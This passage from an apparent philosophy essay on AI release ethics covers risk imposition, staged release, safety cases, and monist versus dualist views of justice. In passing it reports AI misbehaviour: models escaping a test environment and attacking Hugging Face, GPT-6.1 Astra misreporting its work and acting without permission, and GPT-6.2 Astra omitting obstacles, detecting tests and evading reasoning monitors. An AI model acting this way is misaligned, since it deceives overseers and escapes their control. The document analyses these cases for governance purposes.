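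The right not to be exposed to risk can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive to work. Hansson's solution is an exchange. You accept the small risk from my driving, I accept the risk from yours, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. He thinks that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Someone who gets nothing out of the system, or bears far more than her share of its dangers, has grounds for complaint.

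This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A model might give ten million subscribers $50 worth of benefit each, or $500 million in all, while its release gives 10,000 residents of one town, none of whom uses it, an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in an attack on their water supply. The expected loss is ten lives, or $100 million at $10 million per life, a figure in the range that American regulators use. The total benefit is five times as large, but a resident can reply that the subscribers' $500 million does nothing for her. In *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004), Hansson contrasts adding everything up this way with the ethics of clinical trials, where the benefits to each participant are supposed to outweigh the risks to that same participant. The company might answer the resident's complaint by giving the waterworks free defensive tools or by cutting the risk, but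 not just by finding more subscribers.

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains how a risk can wrong somebody even if no harm follows. If I lay traps on land you cross, I take away some of your safe routes, even if you happen to avoid every trap. Oberdiek thinks risk limits a person's autonomy in the same way, by reducing her acceptable options. The hospital patient fits this description fairly well, since the model endangers every hospital she could choose. It is harder to say which option somebody has lost when a risk is tiny and she never hears of it. Some philosophers conclude that only the harm matters in itself, and that we should care about risks because some of them turn into harms.

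### The argument in steps

The case-by-case view can be set out as follows:

1. A release wrongs people if it exposes them to a risk that nobody can justify to them.
2. Whether anybody can justify the risk depends on facts about that release: how likely and how bad the harm is, who bears it, who gains, and what else the company could have done.
3. No procedure, however fair, makes an unjustifiable risk justifiable.
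4. Governance regimes need no principles of justice of their own.
5. A regime affects people only through the decisions made under it.
6. The release decision is therefore the primary object of judgement, and a regime is as good as the decisions it tends to produce.

A utilitarian can accept all of this too, but will say that a favourable sum is exactly what justifies a risk.

The institutional view rejects premise 4. Most of its defenders also reject premise 5, because they think people under an unaccountable founder's power have a complaint even while he chooses well. They can accept premise 3, since a legitimate body's decision can give people a reason to comply even if it is wrong. The single-standard view accepts premise 4 but rejects premise 5. On this view, writing a charter or voting for a statute is also something people do to one another, so the same moral principles apply to it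 directly, whatever releases follow.

Hansson's criterion is also a problem for premise 2. If a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system, anyone approving a release has to know not only the model's test results but also whether the people it endangers get a reasonable share of AI's benefits. A defender of the case-by-case view can count this among the facts about who bears the risk and who gains. That seems logically right to me, but it means that judging one release properly requires knowing a good deal about the system around it.

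### GPT-2 and the choices between yes and no

A company can release a model in stages instead of publishing it all at once or withholding it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only its smallest version, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published bigger versions over the following months and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

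This "staged release" broke with custom. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes a field in which scientists expected one another to put their software online with their papers. He compares this treatment of AI systems to "diplomatic immunity", because the field treated them as scientific knowledge when they were also machines that anyone could use. Staged release also depended on others holding back. While OpenAI was still withholding the full model, an undergraduate said he had reproduced it, and other researchers published their own replica in August. After that, withholding the model protected the public less but hindered honest researchers as much as before.

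In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let people use it through an online interface, so that it could watch for misuse and cut off offenders. Companies now commonly stage access by customer instead of by model size. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, and said in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it "over the coming days". GPT-2's staged release had taken nine months. A few days may be enough to find faults that show up in ordinary use, but leave outside researchers little time to study a model before millions of people have it.

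### What a full assessment asks

Regulators already approve drugs one product at a time, and lawmakers have drafted bills that would forbid releasing an AI model that poses an unreasonable risk. The assessment starts with what the model can do when somebody tries hard to misuse it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses a request and has the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals and add tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may find a better technique later.

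The next step is to assess the safeguards, and different safeguards need different evidence. A company might claim that malicious users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitors would catch them before they did much damage, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Hiring skilled people to attack the refusals tests the first claim but provides little evidence for the third. The model may also cause harm on its own initiative, and vetting customers doesn't prevent that. The company then has to show, for instance, that the model reliably follows instructions or lacks the permissions needed to do damage.

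Testing has become much broader since GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, has sections on attempts to get round the model's refusals, users under 18, mental health, factual errors, deceiving users and obeying restrictions. It also includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

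A judgement about safeguards holds only for a particular form of access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that deployment ranges from letting people use a model online to publishing its weights so that anyone can run a copy. If OpenAI starts letting customers retrain a model, or publishes its weights, its framework requires a new assessment when the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

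Access also determines how much of a mistake the company can undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited use by staff, in ways the existing tests hadn't covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It couldn't have paused access if it had published the weights, because people would have kept their copies. Even a company that can withdraw a model can't undo an attack already carried out with it.

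Finally, the assessment has to consider the effects of withholding a model. Security teams that don't get the model can't use it to find flaws in their own systems, and rivals may release something similar anyway, which reduces the marginal risk of releasing it. These considerations don't always justify a release. But a reviewer who ignores them will approve too few releases, and some people whom a useful model would have protected will be harmed.

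### How a safety case works

A company can answer all these questions and still fail to show how the answers support its decision. A safety case is meant to supply the connection. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note its history in safety-critical industries. An invented example for a model with strong hacking skills might look like this:

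| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Offering the model online to vetted security firms for three months is safe enough, because an outsider is very unlikely to use it to shut down a hospital. |
| **Argument** | An attacker would have to pass the identity check, get past the model's refusals and escape the monitor. |
| **Evidence** | One of 100 fake applicants passed the identity check. Testers got past the refusals in 10 of 200 attempts. The monitor missed 3 of 60 simulated attacks. |
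| **Doubt** | A request disguised well enough to get past the refusals may also fool the monitor. |

If the three barriers fail independently, the probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 40,000. If the doubt is correct and the monitor misses every request that gets past the refusals, the probability is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. That is twenty times higher, with the same test results. The company might respond by testing the barriers together or by narrowing the claim to fewer firms. If it had reported only the three test results, a reader could easily have missed the problem.

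Companies began writing related requirements into their policies before 2026. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares those policies, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to training, before there is a model to release. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Training matters because a model can endanger outsiders before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out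 of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors are to get enough access to check them. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice in September and wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases.

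The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be a great improvement but not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about its reliance on enumerating risks, which can't cover a danger nobody has thought of. He would also like the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that no single level of management has sole power to stop a run.

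OpenAI's leaders later proposed something similar for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open how to enforce this and what part governments might play.

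### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, as it didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

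Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Jain also acknowledged to the *Journal* that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The improvement may have made the fault more serious, because a model that ignores the limits of its task could plausibly do more damage if it also gives up less easily.

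OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear example of a company judging a release by the model's own results. According to thezvi, Altman said on television that the decision was made in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI said that Astra wasn't one of the models whose training it had paused after a security incident that month, and that it hoped to train later models from the same base.

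Outsiders still can't check whether the decision was right. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the report didn't identify them. OpenAI appears not to have published the scores, the standard the model missed, or whether it considered a restricted release. It had published a figure for GPT-6 Astra, from a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, against 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Outsiders can't tell where GPT-6.1 falls between them. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish results and reasoning for "major deployments", which doesn't cover a model it never deploys.

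The missing figures became more important on November 17, when OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers had waited about two to seven weeks beyond the planned October launch for an upgrade, a modest delay. But according to the new model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it communicated poorly about its work. If GPT-6.1 was far worse in this respect, OpenAI applied a sensible standard to both models. If the two were close, OpenAI either lowered the standard or gave other improvements more weight the second time.

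### Can outsiders judge a release?

The gaps in the record on GPT-6.1 suggest an objection to judging releases on their merits. The public can read a charter, but the evidence about a release is on a company's servers, so asking people to judge the release seems pointless. Even published numbers may be hard to use. OpenAI has released its models' scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom notes that they come from the company's internal code and third parties can't verify them.

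Defenders reply that a release can be wrong even if outsiders can't tell, just as a doctor can wrong a patient by prescribing a drug recklessly even if the patient never sees the test results. They add that outsiders also lack information they need to judge institutions. People can read that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release, but they can't easily find out whether it ever tried to.

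Companies can also let more people see the evidence. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the terms for Apollo. It is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish findings based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. The assessors will also begin with training and internal use, so this first round won't give the public an independent verdict on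 a release.

Access doesn't guarantee good evidence, either. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card reports more signs than before that the model can tell when someone is testing it, and in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Test scores can therefore mislead OpenAI's own staff as well as outsiders. The replies successfully defend the standard, but people outside a company still need somebody with the power to demand the evidence. On the case-by-case view, this need is a good reason to have auditors and regulators.

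### Bad luck and bad judgement

Hindsight is also a problem, because after an attack everyone can see which warning mattered, and people may blame careful companies that were unlucky and praise careless ones that were lucky.

Reviewers can avoid hindsight by judging a decision on the evidence that its makers had, or should have gathered, at the time. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report published by DT Next, says that two employees emailed executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. By the employees' account, the executives added no security measures and replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says that it takes such reports seriously. If the employees' account is accurate,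 criticism of the executives doesn't depend on hindsight, because the warning came before the attack and concerned the same weakness.

The long-task model that failed during staff use is harder to judge, since the existing tests hadn't covered its failures. OpenAI takes the episode as support for "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, draws the opposite lesson in Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, arguing that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. A company can fairly call its first surprise bad luck, but after several it has reason to expect another. A decision that makes no allowance for one is then a bad one, even if the particular failure was unforeseeable.

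A safety case written before the release makes these judgements easier, because it records which doubts the company knew about and why it went ahead. Decisions that turn out well should be judged the same way. OpenAI found no strong evidence that people had misused GPT-2, but that doesn't show it was wrong to delay the full release, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that a household was wrong to buy fire insurance.

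## The case for one moral standard at both levels

A legislator who votes to allow untested AI models onto the market and an executive who releases one under that law both expose other people to danger. Monism, the single-standard view, holds that the same basic moral principles apply to both of them. The opposing view is dualism, whose most influential proponent is Rawls. *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice* (Farrelly, 2005) describes it as the position that institutional design and personal conduct require different kinds of fundamental principle.

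Monists still treat assessing a company's charter and assessing a model release as different tasks. They can also believe in more than one principle and care about rights, fairness and welfare, provided that none of these applies to institutions alone.

### What just institutions are for

Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher at New York University, gave monism its best-known defence. Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, accepts that we should rely mainly on institutions to secure justice, because a tax system redistributes income far more efficiently than millions of people could by calculating their own contributions. But he thinks this shows only that institutions are a good means to justice. Similarly, a town may sensibly hire a fire brigade instead of asking every household to keep a pump, but if the brigade is on strike, a man with a bucket should still help put out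 a fire.

Dualists do ask something of individuals. Rawls held that everyone has a duty to comply with just institutions and to help create them where they are missing. Murphy challenges dualists to explain why people should have a duty to promote just institutions but not the aims those institutions serve. The question is most pressing when institutions are bad. Someone in a rich country could spend years campaigning for a global tax that never comes, or give money now to people who need it. If only the campaign counts as a demand of justice, then meeting that demand is the less effective way to help the people whom justice is meant to serve.

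The philosopher Brian Berkey writes in the Blog of the APA's *Early Career Research Spotlight* (2019) that people can apparently reduce injustice without changing society's basic institutions, and he sees no principled reason why justice could never require them to. Marshall argues in *Bringing About Equality* that when the state falls short of equality, individuals have a reason to make up for the shortfall by giving away some of their own wealth, even if this leaves them worse off than they would be in an equal society.

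Suppose no law requires outside testing of AI models. A company might campaign for such a law while releasing its own models untested. Murphy's argument implies that it should also arrange the tests itself. A dualist can agree, because dualists accept ordinary duties not to harm people, which already require care with dangerous products. The two views differ more over how the benefits of AI are shared. If hospitals in poor countries get defensive tools last, a dualist may call a company's gift of those tools generous, while a monist may say the company owed it.

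### Cohen on bargaining and the basic structure

G. A. Cohen, who taught philosophy at Oxford, made a different argument against dualism in *Where the Action Is* (1997). He began with Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Many readers take it to justify high pay for talented people. If a surgeon will do twice as many operations for $400,000 as for $200,000, the higher salary helps her patients, including the poorest.

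Cohen asks why the extra money is necessary. If the surgeon could work harder without it, it is necessary only because she has decided not to, and she would have trouble defending that decision to the poor if she sincerely accepted the difference principle. In an earlier lecture Cohen compared this defence of incentives with a kidnapper's argument. Children should be with their parents, the parents won't get their child back unless they pay, and so they should pay. The parents may be right to accept this reasoning, but the kidnapper can't decently offer it, because he makes the second premise true. Cohen didn't think that well-paid surgeons were as bad as kidnappers, and he allowed everyone some freedom to pursue their own interests. He concluded that a just society needs both just laws and an ethos, a set of shared attitudes that guides everyday choices.

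AI companies can argue the same way. If a company threatens to move its laboratory out of a state that requires testing, and then warns legislators that jobs will be lost, it makes its own premise true. A company has a better excuse if it says it can't pause because a less careful rival would overtake it, since it doesn't control the rival. But if five companies all say this about one another, each helps make true the premise the other four rely on.

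Rawlsians answer that the difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, so a surgeon who bargains within just tax laws has fully complied with it. Cohen replied with a dilemma about what the basic structure includes. If it includes only institutions that the law enforces, that restriction looks arbitrary. Rawls singled out the basic structure because it affects people's lives so profoundly, and family customs about who looks after the children and whose career comes first do too, even though no law enforces them. If the basic structure includes such customs, it is hard to see how principles of justice could apply to them and not to the conduct that keeps them going, because customs consist of what people habitually do and expect of one another.

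A Rawlsian can resist the second half of the dilemma. A custom that women give up their careers may be unjust even if a particular couple who follow it have good reasons and do nothing wrong, so judging a custom is not quite the same as judging each choice people make under it. But a Rawlsian who gives this reply no longer has an explanation for why conduct that does sustain an unjust custom should escape the principles that condemn the custom.

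Business ethicists face Cohen's boundary problem when they ask whether companies belong to the basic structure. In *Corporate Institutions in a Weakened Welfare State* (2013), Blanc and Al-Amoudi argue that the decline of Western welfare states is a reason to count more corporate institutions as part of it. In *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics* (2020), Berkey argues that companies can be bound by justice whether or not they belong to the basic structure, because what matters is how their behaviour affects people's economic and social conditions. Berkey's answer suits AI companies better, because a hospital whose computers go down is harmed just as much whether philosophers classify OpenAI's safety framework as part of the basic structure or as a private association's policy.

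### Rules as tools

Some monists are consequentialists, who judge everything by its results. To them, courts, oversight committees and frontier safety frameworks are tools, and a good one leads to better results than the available alternatives. They judge departures from the rules the same way, so an executive who ignores her company's testing threshold acts rightly if the results are better than if she had followed it, counting the damage to trust and the example she sets.

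This usually doesn't invite executives to break rules whenever they expect better results from doing so, though it seems to. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare explained why in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished critical thinking, which works out which principles would have the best results, from intuitive thinking, which applies principles already learned. He imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no selfish bias, who could think critically about every case. Human beings have limited time and information and easily deceive themselves in their own favour, so they usually do better by sticking to well-chosen rules.

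A made-up calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose an executive wants to exempt a model from testing whenever she feels sure it is safe, and she is right nine times out of ten. Each correct exemption gains $50 million by releasing a useful product sooner, and each mistaken one causes $2 billion of damage. Ten exemptions would gain $450 million and lose $2 billion. Nine of the ten would be better than following the rule, but she can't tell which nine. To break even, she would have to be right about 97.6% of the time. Few people know their own record that accurately, and they are likely to estimate it badly when they are rushing to launch ahead of a rival.

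Hare's critics, among them Bernard Williams, doubted that one person could hold both attitudes. Somebody who knows that a rule is only a tool will be tempted to reconsider it under pressure, when the rule matters most. A company can partly solve this problem in a way one person can't, by letting one group revise the thresholds in a quiet month and requiring another group to apply them at launch. This division fails if the people applying the thresholds can also change them that week.

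Consequentialists can endorse much of Rawls's division of labour. Miklós and Tanyi (2024), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, defend a version of consequentialism in which institutions take over the burden of producing good results and individuals carry it only on special occasions. This is their response to the complaint that consequentialism asks too much of people. Dualists therefore can't win the argument just by pointing out that a division of labour is useful.

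Cohen was not a consequentialist, but he also separated principles from the rules that put them into practice. Johannsen explains in *Cohen on Rawls* that Cohen thought principles of justice justify the rules people should adopt but are unsuited to guiding political practice directly. Johannsen argues that if principles of justice are ultimate in this way, they must apply to personal choice. A monist can therefore apply the same principles to a regulator, a board and an engineer while wanting very different rules for each. A 50-death threshold for catastrophe, such as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, would be absurd as a fundamental principle of justice, since the 49th victim matters as much as the 51st. It may still be a useful rule for deciding when a company must write a report.

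### The executive who obeys and lobbies

Suppose a company's safety framework requires four weeks of outside testing before each release. One of its executives presses the board to cut the period to one week, and asks legislators to drop a bill that would make four weeks compulsory. If the company releases ten models a year, and the last three weeks of testing reveal a serious flaw in one model in 50, the shorter period would let through one flawed model every five years, on average. If her lobbying raises the chance of the change from 10% to 40%, it adds an expected 0.3 flawed releases over those five years, even though every model she has released received the full four weeks of testing.

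On the separate-standards view, the executive is right to comply with the four-week rule, but she is wrong in how she treats the institution. If the rule belongs to a just arrangement, her campaign for a shorter test conflicts with Rawls's duty to support just institutions. If no just arrangement exists yet, she may have a duty to help create one. *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group* quotes the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan on this "pre-institutional duty", which he thinks people have even though institutions specify what justice demands. Rawls limits the duty to cases where it requires little sacrifice. The executive might plead that she would lose her job if she opposed a shorter test, but this doesn't excuse campaigning for one.

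Someone who puts decisions first would find the releases she has signed justified, and would call her lobbying wrong to the extent that it makes unjustifiable releases more likely later. They could condemn her for that risk before anyone is hurt, but they would object to the weakened rule only because of the models that might be released under it. If by luck the board always chose to test for four weeks anyway, they would find little to regret in the change.

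A monist asks why the company should test for four weeks. If the answer is that people outside the company shouldn't have to bear a danger that nobody can justify to them, the same principle applies to the executive both in the boardroom and in the legislator's office. Obeying the rule doesn't excuse her for undermining its purpose. A monist who values people's say in decisions can also object that she is weakening their protection without consulting them, even if luck prevents any harm.

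The verdict depends on the facts. If good evidence showed that the last three weeks of testing found nothing and only kept defensive tools from hospitals, a monist could conclude that she ought to lobby for the change, and the other two views would probably allow it. Lobbying against a safety rule is not wrong in itself. On all three views, it matters whether she has looked honestly at what the testing finds and whether she tells the board and the legislators about it. The monist reaches the verdict most directly, because the dualist needs an extra duty to connect the justice of the rule to the conduct of the person attacking it. This makes monism simpler, but it doesn't prove the dualist wrong.

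### Many hands and professional roles

Suppose the executive succeeds and the company tests its next model for a week. A flaw that would have shown up in the third week then lets criminals into a hospital's computers. She didn't approve the release. The board shortened the test on her advice, the testers did what they could in the time, and the chief executive relied on their report. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it.

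Thompson proposed asking of each person whether her actions or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that ignores subordinates who knew what they were doing and may punish a leader for something she couldn't have known. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the person who warned against the decision like the one who pushed it through. He distrusted the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because everyone could use it. A tester who reported that a week was too short has a good defence, but the executive has a poor one if she had read the figures on what the later weeks found.

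Monists can use Thompson's method, since advising a board and approving a model are both conduct, but a dualist could also adopt all of it. The method also leaves no one responsible for some failures, because several people can each make a small, excusable mistake and together cause a disaster. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations*, argue that groups capable of acting as agents can have the same kinds of obligations as individuals, such as keeping promises and not causing harm. On their view, the company could owe the hospital something even if none of its employees deserved blame.

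The executive might instead argue that her job is to represent the company, that legislators are there to represent the public, and that good laws emerge when each side argues its case. Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher at Harvard, examined defences like this in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). One of his cases is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king, then beheaded him, and went on serving through the Terror. Sanson could say that an executioner's professional duty is to carry out the sentence, whoever is in power. Applbaum argues that a role ordinarily can't make an otherwise wrong act permissible. A lawyer who deceives a jury has still deceived people, even if the profession calls it something else.

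Roles change what people may do by changing the facts. A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient has agreed and the surgeon is trained, and the same principle of respect for people's bodies forbids a stranger to do it. The lobbyist's role could work similarly if the contest were fair, because each side has some licence to argue one-sidedly when someone is there to answer. If no one in the room speaks for the hospital's patients, or only the company has seen the test results, the executive can't rely on an opponent to supply what she leaves out.

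### How much of this applies to a company?

The best-known replies to monism start from the variety of things people rightly care about. In his symposium essay in Scheffler and Munoz-Dardé, Samuel Scheffler presents the division of moral labour as a way to accommodate diverse values. Institutions can secure equality and fair shares, so that individuals can be loyal friends, devoted parents or obsessive musicians without weighing how they spend each evening against the needs of strangers. He denies that this defends self-interest. In *Is the Basic Structure Basic?* (2006), he also rejects Cohen's suggestion that limiting justice to institutions must mean either very little redistribution or unrestrained selfishness.

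Tan defends an "institutional focus" in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck* (2012), which Halliday (2013) credits with renewing and extending the case for Rawls's division. On Tan's view, a parent who has paid her fair taxes can spend money on her daughter's cello lessons without having to show that it wouldn't have done more for the poor.

A company has no daughter and no free evenings. The philosopher Stephanie Collins, in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, considers whether a company, a state or an art gallery could nevertheless complain that morality asks too much of it. She takes the main arguments for protecting people's cherished projects and concludes that none of them protects a collective's:

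- **Mutual help.** Garrett Cullity argues that if I ought to help you find a lost friend, then it must be permissible for you to look for your friend and for me to pursue similar projects. Collins replies that we don't generally think anyone is obliged to help companies fulfil their ambitions.
- **Fair shares.** Murphy thinks it can be unfair to make people do more because others won't do their part. Collins answers that treating one oil company fairly relative to the others may mean requiring all of them to change their business.
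- **A life of one's own.** Williams and Scheffler stress the projects that give meaning to a person's life and the point of view from which she lives it. Collins argues that a collective has weaker claims of this sort because its founders impose its way of making decisions from outside, whereas a person's convictions develop without any such procedure.

Collins's point about fair shares matters for AI companies, which often say it would be unfair to make them wait when their rivals don't. Fairness could equally require every company to wait. A better argument against waiting alone is that it would leave nobody safer, which is a claim about results that evidence can test.

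Heavy demands on a company can harm its employees' private lives. Collins separates what somebody does as a member of an organisation from her life outside it. If a safety review keeps engineers from their families for three months, they have a real complaint, which may even be strong enough to cancel the company's obligation. But they make that complaint as people whom the work harms, as a neighbour might, so the company can't use it to protect its plan to have the best model by Christmas.

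A company may also be unable to do what morality seems to require because its constitution forbids it. Collins accepts this limit but thinks it applies less often than people suppose, since large organisations have informal ways of deciding and many obligations leave them time to change. A board that can't lawfully delay a release this week might be able to amend the charter before the next one. The argument from personal projects is therefore a strong reason to limit an engineer's duties of justice but a weak reason to limit her employer's.

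The objection about public rules applies better to AI governance. Andrew Williams argued in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998) that principles of social justice have to work through rules that people can check are being followed. People can't easily tell whether a surgeon asks for more money out of greed or because the work exhausts her. Cohen replied that an ethos can be real without being precise. In wartime Britain, people expected one another to do their bit although nobody could say exactly how much that was. Companies keep records and give formal reasons, so outsiders can check more of their conduct than of a surgeon's motives. There is also more at stake if companies are dishonest. A four-week testing rule is far easier to enforce than an instruction to treat everyone justly. Monists can accept this as a reason for clear rules, though Williams would say it limits what justice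 itself can require.

Dualists have another reason to limit companies to a narrow task, one that doesn't depend on protecting private life. In *Navigating Our Way Between Market and State*, Smith (2018) traces disagreements about corporate responsibility to deeper ones about which tasks belong to the market and which to the state. If an AI company tried to distribute the benefits of its models as justice requires, it would have to decide which countries deserved its best defensive tools and how much risk they should accept in return. It might decide well, but it would be doing a government's work without a government's authority. A monist can reply that taking over these decisions is also conduct, and that a principle giving people a say in what endangers them forbids a company to decide for everyone. Only monists who think having a say matters in itself can give this reply. Strict consequentialists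 have to ask whether the company would do the job better than the governments it displaced, and in some countries it might.

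## Whether a legitimate process can justify a wrong release

Suppose an honest, independent panel follows its rules but misreads an ambiguous test result and approves a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital. On the case-by-case view, the approval wronged the patients, however honest and independent the panel was. Defenders of the institutional view can agree and still say that the panel had the right to decide, which gave other people a reason to go along with the approval until the panel reversed it. A monist will ask which moral principle, applying to everyone alike, could give people a reason to go along with a mistaken approval.

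A sound process might make a bad decision right after all, or it might give people a reason to comply even though the decision is wrong.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) classifies procedures by whether we can define a fair result independently of the procedure and whether the procedure is sure to produce it.

Two children dividing a cake can achieve **perfect procedural justice**. We know in advance that an equal split is fair. If one child cuts and the other chooses first, the cutter has an incentive to make the pieces equal, so the procedure reliably gives the fair result.

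A criminal trial is an example of **imperfect procedural justice**. It should convict defendants only if they are guilty, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that, so even a fair trial can end in an unjust verdict.

Gambling illustrates **pure procedural justice**. Nobody can say in advance who ought to win at cards. If the players join freely and the bets are fair, any resulting division of the money is fair. But they must actually play the game. Nobody can justify taking the winner's money by arguing that a different fair game might have gone the other way.

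Only pure procedure makes the outcome right by definition, and a release review is mostly more like a trial. There is a correct answer to whether anyone can justify the release's risk to the people exposed to it, but no set of tests is certain to reveal that answer. Suppose a review examines 100 models, ten of which are too dangerous to release. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly holds back five of the other 90. That may be a better record than any alternative would achieve, but one of the 86 models the review approves is still dangerous. The 85 correct approvals don't justify that model's release to the people it harms.

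Reviews have an independent standard to meet, even though reasonable people disagree about how much danger a useful tool is worth. In close cases, the procedure may have to decide. If two ways of staging a release are equally defensible, a vote may be all that can settle the matter. If a company can support 50 hospitals in a trial of a defensive tool and 200 equally needy ones apply, a lottery is fair whoever wins. But if the whole review worked like a lottery, the panel couldn't make a mistake and would have no reason to study the test results. Reviewers study them because they think they might approve the wrong model. A company that answers a critic by saying only that its model passed the company's safety framework is treating an imperfect procedure as if it were a pure one.

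### Raz on deferring to someone who knows better

A procedure may have authority even if it can't make a wrong decision right. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz returned to the question of how anyone could be justified in submitting to another person's will. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by trying to work things out for herself.

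Applied to an engineer whom the panel's approval requires to switch a model on, the argument runs as follows:

1. She already has reasons to help release useful models and not to help release dangerous ones.
2. The panel sees more evidence than she does. Over 100 releases it would make eight mistakes, and she would make 20.
3. She would therefore act on her own reasons more successfully by following the panel.
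4. She gets this benefit only if the panel's decision replaces her own verdict. If she overrode the panel whenever she disagreed, she would be back to 20 mistakes.
5. She can't pick out the panel's eight mistakes in advance, so its authority over her covers some decisions that are wrong.

A consequentialist can accept all of this, since deferring to the panel is a way of making fewer mistakes. The same reasoning limits the panel's authority. If the engineer discovers that the panel was reading results from an earlier version of the model, she would do better to trust her own judgement in that case. A specialist in hospital software might make better decisions than the panel about hospital software in general. And if commercial pressure starts to distort the panel's decisions, its advantage over the engineer shrinks, and so does its authority over her.

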